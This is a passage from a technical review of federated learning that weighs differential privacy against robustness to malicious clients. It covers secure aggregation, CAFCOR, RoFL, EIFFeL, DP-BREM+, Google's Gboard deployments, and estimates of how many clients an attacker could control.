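On CIFAR-10 at a stated ε of 2, the "manipulating the Byzantine" attack lowered accuracy from 50.3% to 43.5% when 10% of clients were malicious, and to 25.5% when 20% were. With 20% malicious, accuracy was 32.8% when the server sampled 40% of clients per round instead of using all of them.

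The protections themselves need little computation. Together, clipping, noise and robust aggregation added 8–16% to the running time per client on MNIST.

### The disputed error bound

The theoretical analysis by Gu and colleagues suggests that the effects of noise and attacks add together when the server adds the noise, but multiply when clients add it. The table below gives the error bounds for the three cases, omitting the factors they share, with ρ measuring the spread of honest updates. The last column uses ρ = 1, f = 20 and √d·σ = 10 for illustration.

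| Noise | Error bound proportional to | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | ρ√(1 + f) | 4.6 |
| Added by clients | (ρ + √d·σ)√(1 + f) | 50 |
| Added by the server | ρ√(1 + f + √d·σ) | 5.6 |

Islamov and colleagues object that the bound for DP-BREM contradicts a known lower bound. They attribute the contradiction to an unrealistic assumption, that honest clients' momentum vectors are independent and identically distributed. For example, a children's hospital and a hospital for older patients will send systematically different vectors. Even clients with similar data do not send independent vectors, because they all compute their gradients on the same sequence of models. The DP-BREM experiments did not meet the assumption, since they used clients with different data.

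The bound also implies, implausibly, that longer training could remove the loss of accuracy due to privacy. To keep the total ε fixed over T rounds, σ has to grow roughly in proportion to √T, yet the bound still shrinks towards zero as T increases. On a fixed dataset, the loss cannot be removed in general, since even a trusted server that estimates a simple average has a squared error of about d/(ε²n²m²). The experiments are therefore better evidence than the theorem that the two effects add up.

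### Using the typical sensitivity of a robust rule

DP-BREM avoids the median because of its worst-case sensitivity, but statisticians have found ways to use the median's much lower sensitivity on typical data. If N records follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1, the values near the median are about 2.5/N apart. With 1,000 records, changing one usually moves the median by only a few thousandths. Changing one record can move the mean by any amount unless the data have a limited range, as *Privately Evaluating Untrusted Black-Box Functions* (2025) points out.

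Local sensitivity is the most that one record can change the result on a particular dataset. If a server measured it and added noise to match, the amount of noise would itself reveal something about the data. Dwork and Lei (2009) solved this problem in *Differential Privacy and Robust Statistics* with a procedure called propose-test-release. The server proposes a limit on the sensitivity, tests privately whether the dataset is safely within it, and releases a noisy answer only if the test succeeds.

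For the median, the server first privately estimates the data's spread, s, using the distance between the upper and lower quartiles. It divides the number line into intervals of width s/N^(1/3) and counts how many records would have to change to move the median out of its interval. Changing one record alters this count by at most 1, so the server needs to add only a little noise when it tests the count. If the count is at least about (ln N)² + 2, the server releases the median with noise proportional to the interval's width. If the test fails, perhaps because the median is near an edge, the server tries again with the intervals shifted by half their width.

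The method needs many records, as this calculation for a bell curve with standard deviation 1 shows.

| Records | Interval width | Changes needed, at best | Changes required to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.29 | 6 | 23 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 27 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 0.06 | 125 | 87 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.013 | 2,690 | 193 |

If each "record" is one client's entire update and there are 100 clients, the test will almost always refuse. The method suits large collections of individual records much better than the updates of a few dozen organisations.

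### From privacy to robustness

Dwork and Lei used robust statistics to obtain privacy. In the opposite direction, Georgiev and Hopkins (2022) proved in *Privacy Induces Robustness* that a private algorithm that rarely fails is automatically robust.

Suppose that an algorithm returns an inaccurate answer on clean data with probability β. By group privacy, the probability of a bad answer after k changed records is at most

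e^(kε) · (β + kδ).

With ε = 0.1, β = 10⁻⁶ and δ = 0, an attacker can change up to 92 records and the chance of a bad answer stays below 1%. That is just under 1% of a dataset of 10,000 records. If δ is 10⁻⁵ instead, the limit falls to about 33 records.

Robust statistics usually aims to tolerate a fixed share of bad data, such as 10%. Tolerating 1,000 bad records out of 10,000 would require a β of about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁶ and a similarly tiny δ. Repeating the algorithm until failure becomes this unlikely would not help, since each repetition leaks more about the data. Georgiev and Hopkins show that the most accurate private methods for many basic statistical problems fail this rarely, but they are often too slow to use.

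The theorem also transfers computational difficulty from robust estimation to private estimation. One example is estimating an average with d coordinates, only k of them non-zero. With unlimited computing time, about k·log d records suffice even when the method must be both private and robust. If a conjecture in complexity theory holds, efficient robust methods need about k² records, so efficient private methods that almost never fail face a similar limit.

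### From robustness to privacy

Two papers independently introduced the same way to make any robust estimator private. *Robustness Implies Privacy in Statistical Estimation* (Hopkins, Kamath and colleagues, 2022) focused on efficient methods for many dimensions. *From Robustness to Privacy and Back* (Asi, Ullman and Zakynthinou, 2023) examined how closely the lowest possible error of private estimators matches that of robust ones.

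The method scores each possible answer t by the smallest number of records that would have to change for the robust estimator to return t. It then picks an answer at random, with probability proportional to e^(−ε·score/2).

For example, the method could estimate the median of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 by returning a whole number from 0 to 10. The true median is 5, so that answer needs no changes to the data. One value would have to change to make the median 3, 4, 6 or 7, two to make it 1, 2, 8 or 9, and three to make it 0 or 10. At ε = 2, the method returns 5 with probability 32% and a number from 3 to 7 with probability 79%.

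Now suppose the dataset contains 101 copies of each value. Moving the median away from 5 then takes at least 51 changes. Even with much stronger privacy (ε = 0.1), the method returns 5 about 76% of the time and a value between 3 and 7 more than 99.8% of the time.

Privacy holds because changing one record changes each score by at most 1, and so changes each answer's weight by a factor of at most e^(ε/2). The sum of the weights changes by at most the same factor, so each answer's probability changes by a factor of at most e^ε.

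Accuracy follows from robustness, because an answer far from the truth has a high score and so a low probability. But there may be many more distant answers than close ones, and their number grows exponentially with the number of quantities to estimate. The dataset therefore has to be large enough to keep the combined probability of the distant answers low.

*Private Robust Estimation by Stabilizing Convex Relaxations* (2021) gives two reasons why robustness alone does not guarantee privacy. First, privacy must hold for every dataset, but robustness usually assumes well-behaved data. Second, privacy limits the influence of ordinary records as well as outliers. The random choice of answer avoids both problems because its privacy proof works for any estimator and any data, and only its accuracy depends on robustness.

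For a single quantity, Asi and colleagues proved that, ignoring logarithmic factors, the best private error at a given ε is essentially the same as the best robust error when an attacker corrupts about 1/ε records. At ε = 0.1, that is about ten records. For d quantities, their general method for converting a robust estimator into a private one requires an estimator that tolerates about d/ε corrupted records. For a network with 1,663,370 parameters at ε = 1, the dataset would need more than 3.3 million records to keep the corrupted share below half.

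The specific problem of estimating an average is easier. Hopkins and colleagues designed a private method that runs in polynomial time for data with a variance of 1 in every direction and few extreme values. If the true average has length at most R, the number of records needed for an error of α is of order

d/α² + d/(αε) + d·log(R)/ε,

ignoring logarithmic factors. For d = 10,000, α = 0.1, ε = 1 and R = 100, these terms are 1,000,000, 100,000 and about 46,000. Privacy therefore requires roughly 15% more data than estimation without it. The same method is also robust, and if an attacker corrupts a small share η of the records, the error rises by only about η. In this setting, one algorithm provides both guarantees at little extra cost.

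These results mostly concern the average of an underlying population, whereas the goal in federated learning is to estimate the average of the honest updates that clients actually sent. *Computation-Utility-Privacy Tradeoffs in Bayesian Estimation* (2026) shows that the conversion from robustness to privacy also works for properties of the data themselves. Applying this conversion to neural-network training would still be difficult, because training releases a new result in every round and polynomial-time methods can be far too slow for millions of parameters.

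### Why the lower bound for untrusted servers still holds

The theorems that link privacy and robustness assume that a trusted party has all the records. They do not contradict the lower bound of Allouah and colleagues, which applies when the server is not trusted. The proof of the bound's interaction term relies on every client's messages being private, so it does not apply when a trusted server receives updates without noise.

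The theorems also assume that corrupted records pass through a correctly run private algorithm. A trusted server can guarantee this, but under local privacy the clients do the randomisation themselves, so malicious clients can skip it.

Trusting the server does not remove the error caused by differences between honest clients. In the earlier example of 90 clients with the value x and ten with −x, even a trusted server could not tell whether the ten were malicious. The statistical theorems avoid this problem by assuming that all clean records come from the same distribution, which hospitals with different patients cannot guarantee.

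## Can shared secrets or cryptography replace some of the clients' noise?

Clients who do not trust the server can still keep most of the privacy noise out of the final model by hiding their updates with masks or noise that cancel when the server adds the updates together. Secure aggregation uses cryptographic masks, which hide each update completely, so the server cannot filter out malicious ones. CAFCOR uses noise shared between pairs of clients, which leaves the updates visible enough for the server to filter. Both methods rely on clients to keep secrets, which malicious clients may reveal.

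### How secure aggregation hides an update

*RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) describes the standard protocol and extends it. Each pair of clients agrees on a secret seed, and both clients feed it into the same random-number generator to produce a mask as long as an update. One adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it. The arithmetic wraps round at a fixed limit, like the hours on a clock, so a masked value is equally likely to be any number in the allowed range.

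The next table shows three clients with one-number updates, using arithmetic that returns to 0 after 99.

| Client | Update | Masks | Message to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | +31, +88 | 23 |
| B | 7 | −31, +52 | 28 |
| C | 5 | −88, −52 | 65 |

The messages add up to 116, which wraps round to 16, the correct sum of the updates. No single message reveals anything about its client's value. If a client loses its connection, the other clients help the server reconstruct the missing masks.

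The exact sum can leak information about one person, so differential privacy still requires noise, but the noise now only has to hide each client's contribution to the sum. If the sum needs noise with standard deviation σC in each coordinate, each of n clients can add independent noise with standard deviation σC/√n. With 100 clients, that is a tenth of what each would add under local privacy, and the total noise is the same as if a trusted server had added it.

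But the server can then no longer use any defence that inspects individual updates, because it cannot measure distances between masked vectors, compare their directions or take their median. Computing a robust rule on encrypted updates is possible in principle but takes a lot of computation. Allouah and colleagues explain that averaging encrypted numbers is efficient because it only needs addition, whereas rules such as the median require comparisons, which are slow on encrypted data, especially for long vectors.

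Basic secure aggregation does not guarantee a correct sum. A malicious client can hide its update with one mask and report a different mask when the server removes the masks, which can change the sum arbitrarily.

### When clients leave out their share of the noise

Malicious clients can also weaken the privacy of honest ones by adding no noise. If f of the n clients do this, the variance of the total noise falls to (n − f)/n of what the guarantee requires. A client does the same harm if it adds its share of the noise but tells the server what it added, because the server can then subtract that noise.

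Honest clients can compensate in advance. Each must multiply the standard deviation of its share by

√(n/(n − f)) = 1/√(1 − f/n).

The table shows this factor, together with the ε that results if nobody compensates and the intended value for a single release was 0.1.

| Share of clients adding no noise | Noise left in the sum | Factor for honest clients | ε without compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
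| 1% | 99.5% | 1.005 | 0.1005 |
| 10% | 95% | 1.05 | 0.105 |
| 33% | 82% | 1.22 | 0.12 |
| 50% | 71% | 1.41 | 0.14 |
| 90% | 32% | 3.16 | 0.32 |

A minority of malicious clients can therefore do little damage this way, and protecting against them reduces accuracy only slightly. The system has to choose the factor before it knows which clients are malicious, so if every client is honest, the sum contains slightly more noise than necessary.

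The calculation fails if someone can create clients at will. *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (2025) warns that a malicious server can fill a training round with fake clients, known as Sybils. Suppose 99 of the 100 clients in a round are fake. The server knows their updates and masks, so it can subtract them and recover the one honest update, protected only by that client's share of the noise. To be safe, the client would have to add ten times as much noise as planned, which is the full amount that local privacy requires.

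### CAFCOR: noise that cancels between pairs

CAFCOR, the 2025 method of Allouah and colleagues, also uses opposite terms, but the terms are Gaussian noise of limited size rather than masks. Each pair of clients exchanges a seed once, in an encrypted round before training. In every training round, each client clips its gradient. Each pair then uses its seed to generate a shared noise vector, which one client adds to its clipped gradient and the other subtracts. Each client also adds a small independent noise vector. Clients send the momentum of these noisy gradients, and the server applies the CAF filter.

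Suppose that three clients hold the values 1.0, 1.2 and 0.8, which average 1.0.

| Client | True value | Shared noise | Independent noise | Message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | +3 with B, −2 with C | +0.2 | 2.2 |
| B | 1.2 | −3 with A, +4 with C | −0.1 | 2.1 |
| C | 0.8 | +2 with A, −4 with B | +0.2 | −1.0 |

The messages average 1.1. All the shared noise has cancelled, and the error of 0.1 comes from the independent noise.

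Now suppose the filter removes C. The average of the other two messages is 2.15, although their true values average 1.1. The noise that A and B share still cancels, but the noise they share with C does not. If the filter instead gives C half weight, the result is 1.52, compared with 1.04 for the same weighted average of the true values. A client that loses its connection also leaves noise uncancelled, just as one removed by the filter does.

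Even a perfect filter therefore leaves some shared noise behind. If it removes exactly the f malicious clients, each honest update still contains f shared terms with no partner. The noise in the honest average then has a variance per coordinate of

(f·σ_s² + σ_i²)/(n − f),

where σ_s is the standard deviation of each shared term and σ_i that of the independent one. A malicious client cannot prevent the honest clients' noise from cancelling among themselves.

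The filter is reasonably fast. With 30 clients, three of them malicious, and ten million parameters, it took 100 times as long as plain averaging, while SMEA took about 117,000 times as long. To generate the noise, each client also has to draw about 43 million random values per round with 100 clients and the 431,080-parameter network from the experiments.

### What colluding clients can reveal

A server that knows a shared seed can regenerate the noise and subtract it. Allouah and colleagues therefore define privacy relative to the secrets the server has learned. Their guarantee, secret-based local differential privacy, requires the usual (ε, δ) bound to hold for everything the clients send during training, given a particular set of disclosed seeds. The guarantee covers each client's entire dataset. If the server knows every seed, the definition becomes ordinary local differential privacy.

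Suppose that q of the f malicious clients disclose their seeds. Over T rounds with clipping bound C, the guarantee holds if

[(n − q)σ_s² + σ_i²] / [1 + σ_s²/((f − q)σ_s² + σ_i²)] ≥ 16C²T·ln(1/δ)/ε².

The numerator is roughly the noise that the server cannot remove from one update. The denominator accounts for the fact that adding the honest updates together also removes noise, because their shared terms cancel. The independent noise and the noise shared with malicious clients who keep their seeds secret, (f − q)σ_s², still protect each update after this cancellation.

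Setting σ_s to zero gives the requirement for local privacy, which is the baseline for the next table. The table applies the condition to 100 clients, ten of them malicious, assuming that the filter removes exactly those ten. Its figures are standard deviations relative to the baseline.

| Arrangement | Noise in one update | Noise in the average of honest updates |
|---|---|---|
| Local privacy | 1 | 1 |
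| CAFCOR, all ten disclose their seeds, σ_s = σ_i | 1.48 | 0.49 |
| CAFCOR, none discloses, no independent noise | 1.04 | 0.33 |
| Trusted server | 0 | 0.11 |

Each update in CAFCOR is at least as noisy as under local privacy, so malicious updates are no easier to recognise. CAFCOR's benefit comes entirely from the noise cancelling out after filtering.

The version without independent noise is risky. Allouah and colleagues show that it satisfies their condition if at least one malicious client keeps its seeds secret. But an attacker might add its shared noise correctly and falsify only its data. If every supposedly malicious client does this or is honest, all the shared terms cancel and the server can calculate the exact sum of the updates. An operator who cannot be sure that some noise will remain should keep the independent term.

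If clients add independent noise, the guarantee weakens gradually when more of them collude than expected. In the second row of the table, if 99 clients disclosed their seeds, the last client would be protected only by its independent noise, and its ε would be about 6.7 times the intended value.

### CAFCOR's accuracy between local and central privacy

When all malicious clients collude with the server, and the loss is strongly convex, the error of CAFCOR is at most of order

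(f + 1)d/(n²ε²) + f/(nε²) + (f/n)·G²,

ignoring logarithms and constants. G again measures how much honest clients' gradients differ. The first term usually dominates when the model has more parameters than there are clients and their data are similar. For comparison, the best possible privacy error is of order d/(nε²) under local privacy and d/(n²ε²) with a trusted server.

With 100 clients and ten attackers, the first term is about 11% of the error under local privacy and 11 times the error under central privacy. With no attackers, it matches the error under central privacy. But if the malicious share stays at a tenth as the number of clients grows, CAFCOR's error remains about a tenth of the local error and never falls to the central error. Replacing the filter with the trimmed mean would make the proven bound n times worse and remove the advantage over local privacy. Allouah and colleagues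 leave open whether any algorithm could do better under the same privacy definition.

In the CAFCOR experiments, 100 clients with similar data trained an image network for 30 rounds, and the attackers used the "a little is enough" attack. With five attackers and no collusion, CAFCOR reached 83% accuracy on MNIST and 72% on Fashion-MNIST, the same as a trusted server with no attackers. When all five colluded, accuracy fell by 8% on MNIST and barely changed on Fashion-MNIST. With ten attackers, collusion reduced accuracy more, especially on MNIST, but CAFCOR still did much better than training under local privacy, which struggled to exceed 30% even without attackers.

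The privacy guarantees in these tests were very weak. The client-level ε was 26.4 or 27.8 on MNIST and 39.6 on Fashion-MNIST. At ε = 26.4, the definition allows one client's data to make an outcome about 290 billion times as likely. The tests are good evidence that shared noise works better than independent noise at the same ε, but they do not show that a model can be useful and also have meaningful client-level privacy.

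### Proving that a hidden update is short enough

Systems that keep updates hidden can instead require each client to prove something about its update. A zero-knowledge proof convinces the server that a statement about a secret number is true without revealing the number. In RoFL, the client first sends a commitment for each entry of its update. A commitment hides a value but prevents the client from changing it later. The server can add up commitments without learning the individual values, and when the masks cancel it can recover the sum of the updates.

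Each client also attaches a proof that its update's length is at most C. Lycklama and colleagues require the client to prove both that the squares of the entries have a small sum and that every entry is small. The second proof is necessary because large numbers wrap round. In arithmetic that returns to 0 after 99, an entry of 10 has a square of 0. The system also checks that the masks are consistent, which basic secure aggregation does not do.

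The proofs take a lot of computation. For an update with 8,192 entries and a limit on each entry, a client needed 5.5 seconds to generate the proof on a cloud machine with 16 virtual processors, and the server needed 0.57 seconds to check it. The commitments and proof were about 1.6 MB. These times and sizes grow in proportion to the number of parameters, so the largest model in the evaluation, with 818,000 parameters, would need about nine minutes of proving and 157 MB per client per round without further optimisation.

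The server can save work by checking only a random sample of entries, chosen after the clients have committed to their values. If 1,000 of 100,000 entries exceed the limit and the server checks 5% of them, the chance of missing every violation is negligible. If only ten entries exceed it, the chance is about 60%. Sampling works for a limit on each entry but not for one on the total length, since a single huge entry can make the sum of squares wrap round. For total length, RoFL can train a smaller set of parameters that determines changes to the whole model. The server can also check one round's proofs while clients train for the next, and undo the earlier round if a proof fails.

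### Checks beyond length

*EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that can check any property of a single update that is testable using only additions and multiplications. Its examples include the update's length, its distance from a reference update that the server computes on public data, and its similarity in direction to the previous global update.

The clients verify one another's proofs using secret sharing, which splits a number into pieces that reveal nothing about it until enough of them are combined. To share the number 7 so that any two clients can recover it, one can choose a random line that equals 7 at x = 0, such as 7 + 3x, and give three clients its values at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 13 and 16. Any two clients can work out the line and therefore the secret, but a single value is compatible with any secret. To tolerate more colluding clients,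 one needs a curve of higher degree. Extra shares also let the server correct false ones, as error-correcting codes repair a damaged message.

Clients can add up their shares of different updates, so the server recovers only the sum of the updates that pass the checks. The guarantee holds if fewer than about a third of clients are malicious. The proof allows the server to deviate from the protocol to try to learn about the updates, but assumes that it doesn't try to undermine the checks.

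Roy Chowdhury and colleagues also criticise RoFL because it can detect a malformed update but cannot remove it from the sum. The server then has to abandon the round, so one client could stall training by repeatedly sending bad updates. EIFFeL removes such updates and continues with the rest.

The next table gives the system's resource use with 100 clients, ten of them malicious. The system first compresses each update with a random projection, which roughly preserves lengths and angles.

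| Dataset | Network parameters | Entries after compression | Time per round | Data per client |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 1,000 | 2.4 s | 13.3 MB |
| Fashion-MNIST | 70,000 | 5,000 | 10.7 s | 65.8 MB |
| CIFAR-10 | 273,000 | 10,000 | 20.5 s | 132 MB |

On the first two datasets, the defences worked about as well as they did on visible updates. On CIFAR-10, compression reduced accuracy by about 7%. Without compression, if the requirements grew at the same rate, each round would take about nine minutes and 3.6 GB per client.

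The overhead is proportional to f·n·d, so if the malicious share stays the same, doubling the number of clients roughly quadruples it. For updates with 1,000 entries, a round took 2.4 seconds with 100 clients and 7 seconds with 200. That overhead is manageable for a group of hospitals but would not work for a round with many thousands of phones.

EIFFeL cannot run Krum, the median or the CAF filter, because these compare updates with one another. BREA, an earlier system, runs Multi-Krum on hidden updates, but it reveals the distance between every pair of updates. It was also 18.5 times slower than EIFFeL with 250 clients. For some of EIFFeL's checks, the server needs public data to set the thresholds. In the experiments, the server had 10,000 images from the same collection that the clients used.

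### Attacks that pass a length check

A valid proof of an update's length doesn't show the update's direction or the labels used to compute it. Lycklama and colleagues tested backdoor attacks against a bound of 1.5 times the median update length, with no privacy noise. The bound stopped attackers who tried to plant a backdoor in one round by sending a very large update. It also kept attack success below 10% when one malicious client took part in every round and targeted common inputs, such as ordinary 7s.

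Rare inputs were again the most vulnerable. A single attacker in each round could make the model read European-style 7s as 1s half the time after 75 rounds. The same success rate took 500 rounds with photos of Southwest Airlines planes. Adding a pixel pattern to common images made them behave like rare ones and raised attack success by more than 85% on handwritten digits and 25% on CIFAR-10.

The check also becomes less useful as the number of attackers grows. Attack success on ordinary 7s was close to zero when up to 6.6% of the clients in a round were malicious, but above 50% when 26.7% were. Lycklama and colleagues argue that an attacker can rarely get into every round when the server selects a few clients from a very large population. However, a malicious member of a consortium can attack every round if the same twenty organisations always take part.

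The server can set the bound using the median of the update lengths that clients report, but these reports disclose exact information about each client. Although Lycklama and colleagues consider this leak marginal in practice, a formal differential privacy guarantee would have to account for it.

### Jointly generated noise in DP-BREM+

Neither RoFL nor EIFFeL limits what the sum reveals. If clients added their shares of the noise before the check, the check would be almost useless. With a million parameters, 100 clients, a clipping bound of 1 and noise with a standard deviation equal to the sensitivity, each client's share of the noise has length about 100. The check would have to accept updates of that length, so a malicious client could shift the model up to about 100 times as far as an honest client could.

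DP-BREM+, by Gu and colleagues, avoids this by checking the update and generating the noise separately. Its purpose is to give the same result as DP-BREM without a trusted server. Each round has three phases:

1. Each client clips its momentum difference itself, instead of leaving this to the server as in DP-BREM, and uses EIFFeL to prove that the result is no longer than C.
2. The clients jointly generate shares of one vector of Gaussian noise, with the standard deviation that a trusted server would have used.
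3. The clients add their shares of the valid updates to their shares of the noise, and the server reconstructs only the noisy total.

In DP-BREM+, nobody knows or controls the noise vector. It is as if each person in a group secretly wrote down a number from 0 to 9 and the group kept only the last digit of the total. If at least one person picks at random, independently of the others, the result is random and no one else can predict it. DP-BREM+ converts hidden random values into Gaussian noise without revealing them.

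Malicious clients therefore cannot omit their part of the noise, replace it with something harmful or disclose it to the server. Honest clients don't have to add extra noise to make up for missing shares, and the length check can use the true bound C. Clients still have to clip the gradient of each record themselves, because the proof covers only the total difference. A malicious client that skips this clipping endangers only the privacy of its own records.

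Gu and colleagues describe the protocol as secure against a malicious minority of clients, but EIFFeL's guarantee holds only if fewer than about a third are malicious, so operators should plan for the stricter limit. DP-BREM+ also inherits DP-BREM's weaknesses, including understated ε values and vulnerability to some attacks that use updates of valid length.

Gu and colleagues did not run the cryptographic version of DP-BREM, so its speed remains unknown. They reasoned that its accuracy would be identical to DP-BREM's, which is plausible apart from rounding. The proofs and the noise generation each take work proportional to f·n·d. Judging by EIFFeL's timings, which do not include generating noise, a network with hundreds of thousands of parameters would probably be slow without compression.

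### Verified noise and trusted hardware

Researchers have more recently sought more efficient ways to guarantee genuine noise. *Harnessing Sparsification in Federated Learning* (2025) splits the server's role among several servers, each of which generates noise and distributes it in secret shares. A compromised server could choose enormous noise values and ruin the model. Existing methods for jointly sampling Gaussian-like noise prevent this, but according to the paper they are far too slow for federated learning, even when every server follows the protocol.

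Its alternative is to run a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the hidden noise, which is much less work than proving how each value was generated. Like tests on clients' updates, this test alone cannot catch genuine-looking noise arranged in a harmful direction. The paper also considers noise with a fixed maximum size, which limits the damage but doesn't establish that the noise is correct. Using several servers also requires that they do not all collude. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues consider this unrealistic for a company that trains on its own users' data, because a second, independent organisation would have to do an equal share of the work.

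*VFEFL* (2025) uses functional encryption, which lets the server decrypt only a chosen function of the clients' updates. Clients also prove that they encrypted their updates correctly. The scheme needs only two honest clients, even if all the others collude. But if only two are honest, the colluders can subtract their own updates from a plain sum to get the total of the two honest clients' updates, and encryption adds no noise to that total.

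*End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) addresses a server that might cheat during aggregation. The server publishes a proof that it applied the agreed robust rule to every valid update, without revealing which clients it excluded. Clients can therefore verify the filtering, but the server sees all the updates unencrypted, so clients must still trust it with their private data.

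Trusted hardware could remove the conflict with filtering more directly. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that keeps its data hidden from the machine's owner and can prove to others which program it is running. Clients could send their exact updates to a program running in this environment, which would filter them and add noise once, as a trusted server does.

*Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* combines this hardware with audits by clients and is meant to scale to many devices. Both the sum and the server's choice of participants need protection, because a server that chooses Sybils can defeat the privacy guarantee. Some private training methods also select clients by how often they have taken part and reuse noise from earlier rounds to reduce the total noise. A server that lied about this history could weaken the guarantee without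 changing the aggregation code.

With the hardware, clients have to trust the manufacturer and the program instead of the server's operator. Allouah and colleagues note that this approach requires specialised equipment and that researchers have found vulnerabilities that sometimes exposed the data the hardware was supposed to protect.

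## How closely do the experiments resemble deployed systems?

The best-documented deployments differ greatly from the experiments. Google trains keyboard models on data from millions of phones and adds privacy noise centrally. Most experiments that combine privacy noise with attacks use small image collections and a few dozen simulated clients, often with 10–20% of them malicious. They are a better guide to federated learning among a small group of hospitals than across millions of phones.

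### Google's keyboard models

Gboard, Google's keyboard for Android, uses small language models to suggest words and correct typing. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes more than twenty of them, with 2.4 to 6.4 million parameters each. Each model is trained on phones in one language and country, from about 0.8 million to 16.6 million phones per model. At least 6,500 phones send an update in each round, and the server adds noise, using a noise multiplier of 7. The privacy guarantee covers all the data on one device, so a person with two phones gets weaker protection.

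Phones take part only when they are charging and on a suitable network, so the server cannot draw the random samples that the usual privacy accounting for DP-SGD requires. Google instead uses DP-FTRL, which adds noise to the running total of updates. Its privacy guarantee depends on how many rounds a phone joins and how far apart those rounds are. A timer keeps each phone out of training for two to six days after it contributes.

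*Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (Xu and Zhang, 2024) reports that by February 2024 Gboard had more than 30 language models trained with federated learning and differential privacy, with ε between 0.994 and 13.69 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. The lowest ε required more than 12,000 phones in each of 2,000 rounds, with no phone joining more than two rounds. *A Hassle-free Algorithm for Private Learning in Practice* (2024) gives further figures showing how much a large population helps.

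*Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, September 2026) describes a new system in which phones upload encrypted training data instead of updates. A program inside trusted hardware on Google's servers decrypts the data, computes the updates, adds noise and releases only the private result. The operator can see which uploads each round uses but not what they contain. This departs from the original idea of federated learning, in which data never leave the phone, but Google had already proposed a broader definition in 2024.

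| Gboard model | Phones available | Phones per round | ε at δ = 10⁻¹⁰ | Who adds the noise | Can the operator inspect one phone's update? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese in Portugal, 2024 | 0.83 million | 6,000 | 8.19 | Server | Yes, unless secure aggregation hides it |
| Indonesian, 2024 | 8.9 million | 6,500 | 3.93 | Server | Yes, unless secure aggregation hides it |
| Portuguese in Brazil, 2024 | 16.6 million | 12,000 | 0.98 | Server | Yes, unless secure aggregation hides it |
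| English, 2026 | 11.8 million uploads | 6,500 | about 4 | Program in trusted hardware | No |

Only two of the models that Xu and colleagues described in 2023 used secure aggregation, which slowed training noticeably.

The new system improves privacy mainly through scheduling. Because all the uploads are already stored, it can spread each phone's contributions evenly. For the English model, no phone took part in more than 3 of 5,000 rounds, compared with 8 under the old system. In a live test with 3.5 million phones in each group, the best new model matched the existing one on typing speed and corrections. Its privacy loss, measured in zCDP, which suits Gaussian noise, was 0.215, compared with 0.641 for the existing model. At δ = 10⁻¹⁰, these values correspond to ε of about 4.1 and 7.5.

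Apple also uses federated learning for Siri's speech recognition, and Meta has a federated learning system that combines phones' updates inside trusted hardware. Daly and colleagues mention both but give no ε for either.

None of the Gboard models relies on local privacy. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to private synthetic data, calls local privacy for all of a user's data "currently not practical" on phones. If each of 6,500 phones added as much noise as the Gboard server does, the sum of their updates would contain about 80 times as much noise.

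### What a malicious phone could do

In Xu and colleagues' published algorithm, each phone clips its own update. They state that the privacy guarantee holds for well-behaved clients. That limitation is reasonable for privacy, because a phone that skips clipping mainly endangers its own data. To limit an attacker's influence, however, the server would have to clip the updates again, and under secure aggregation it cannot do so without the kind of proofs that RoFL provides.

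The 2026 system closes this gap differently, by having the trusted program compute the updates, so a malicious phone can choose its data but not its update. The program could also filter exact updates before adding noise, but Daly and colleagues report no tests with malicious clients.

Even with enforced clipping, the group-privacy bound at ε = 4 would allow one malicious phone to raise the probability of a bad model from 1% to 55%. For two malicious phones, the bound exceeds 100%, so it sets no limit.

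Limiting how many rounds each phone can join makes some attacks harder. Many experiments place an attacker in every round. If a phone can join only 3 of 5,000 rounds, an attacker needs at least 1,667 phones to be present in every round, a number equal to about 0.014% of the 11.8 million uploads.

### How many clients could an attacker control?

Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Google, argued in *Back to the Drawing Board* that the literature greatly exaggerated the share of malicious clients. They noted that earlier work on untargeted attacks typically simulated 50 to 100 clients and made 20–50% of them malicious. For an app with a billion installations, 25% would mean 250 million phones.

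They judged two kinds of attack to be realistic on phones. An attacker who only corrupts the data on a device might reach 0.1% of clients. One who breaks into the device and sends arbitrary updates might reach 0.01%. The next table shows accuracy under their attacks when the server used a plain average. The Purchase dataset consists of shopping records.

| Dataset | No attack | 0.1% of clients corrupt their data | 0.01% of clients send arbitrary updates |
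|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

Plain averaging still trained a usable model when 0.01% of clients were malicious, but accuracy fell by nine or ten points, which is not negligible. With a robust aggregation rule or simple norm clipping, accuracy fell by less than one point in most settings, even when 1% of clients were malicious. Shejwalkar and colleagues concluded that defences that need little computation are enough for production systems.

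That conclusion covers only untargeted attacks and assumes that the operator keeps out fake accounts. The tests did not include privacy noise. Backdoors on rare inputs are a harder case, though Wang and colleagues' 2020 attacks still used 0.5–1% of clients, well above the shares in the table.

The cost argument is also weaker for small populations. Shejwalkar and colleagues put the price of a phone at about $25. For the Portuguese model in Portugal, 0.01% of the population is 83 phones, which would cost about $2,000, and 1% would cost about $210,000. The attacker would still have to break into the phones' software, avoid Google's checks for tampered devices and keep up with changes to the app. This work would probably cost far more than the phones.

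Later work has mostly refined these estimates. In *Fake or Compromised?*, Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024) distinguish between taking over real devices and creating fake ones. They expect less than 1% of clients to be malicious in well-protected applications such as Gboard, but more than 10% where attackers can register fake clients, for example by running many emulated phones on one computer. In their hybrid attack, the attacker takes over a few real devices, trains an image generator on their data, and gives the generated data to many fake clients.

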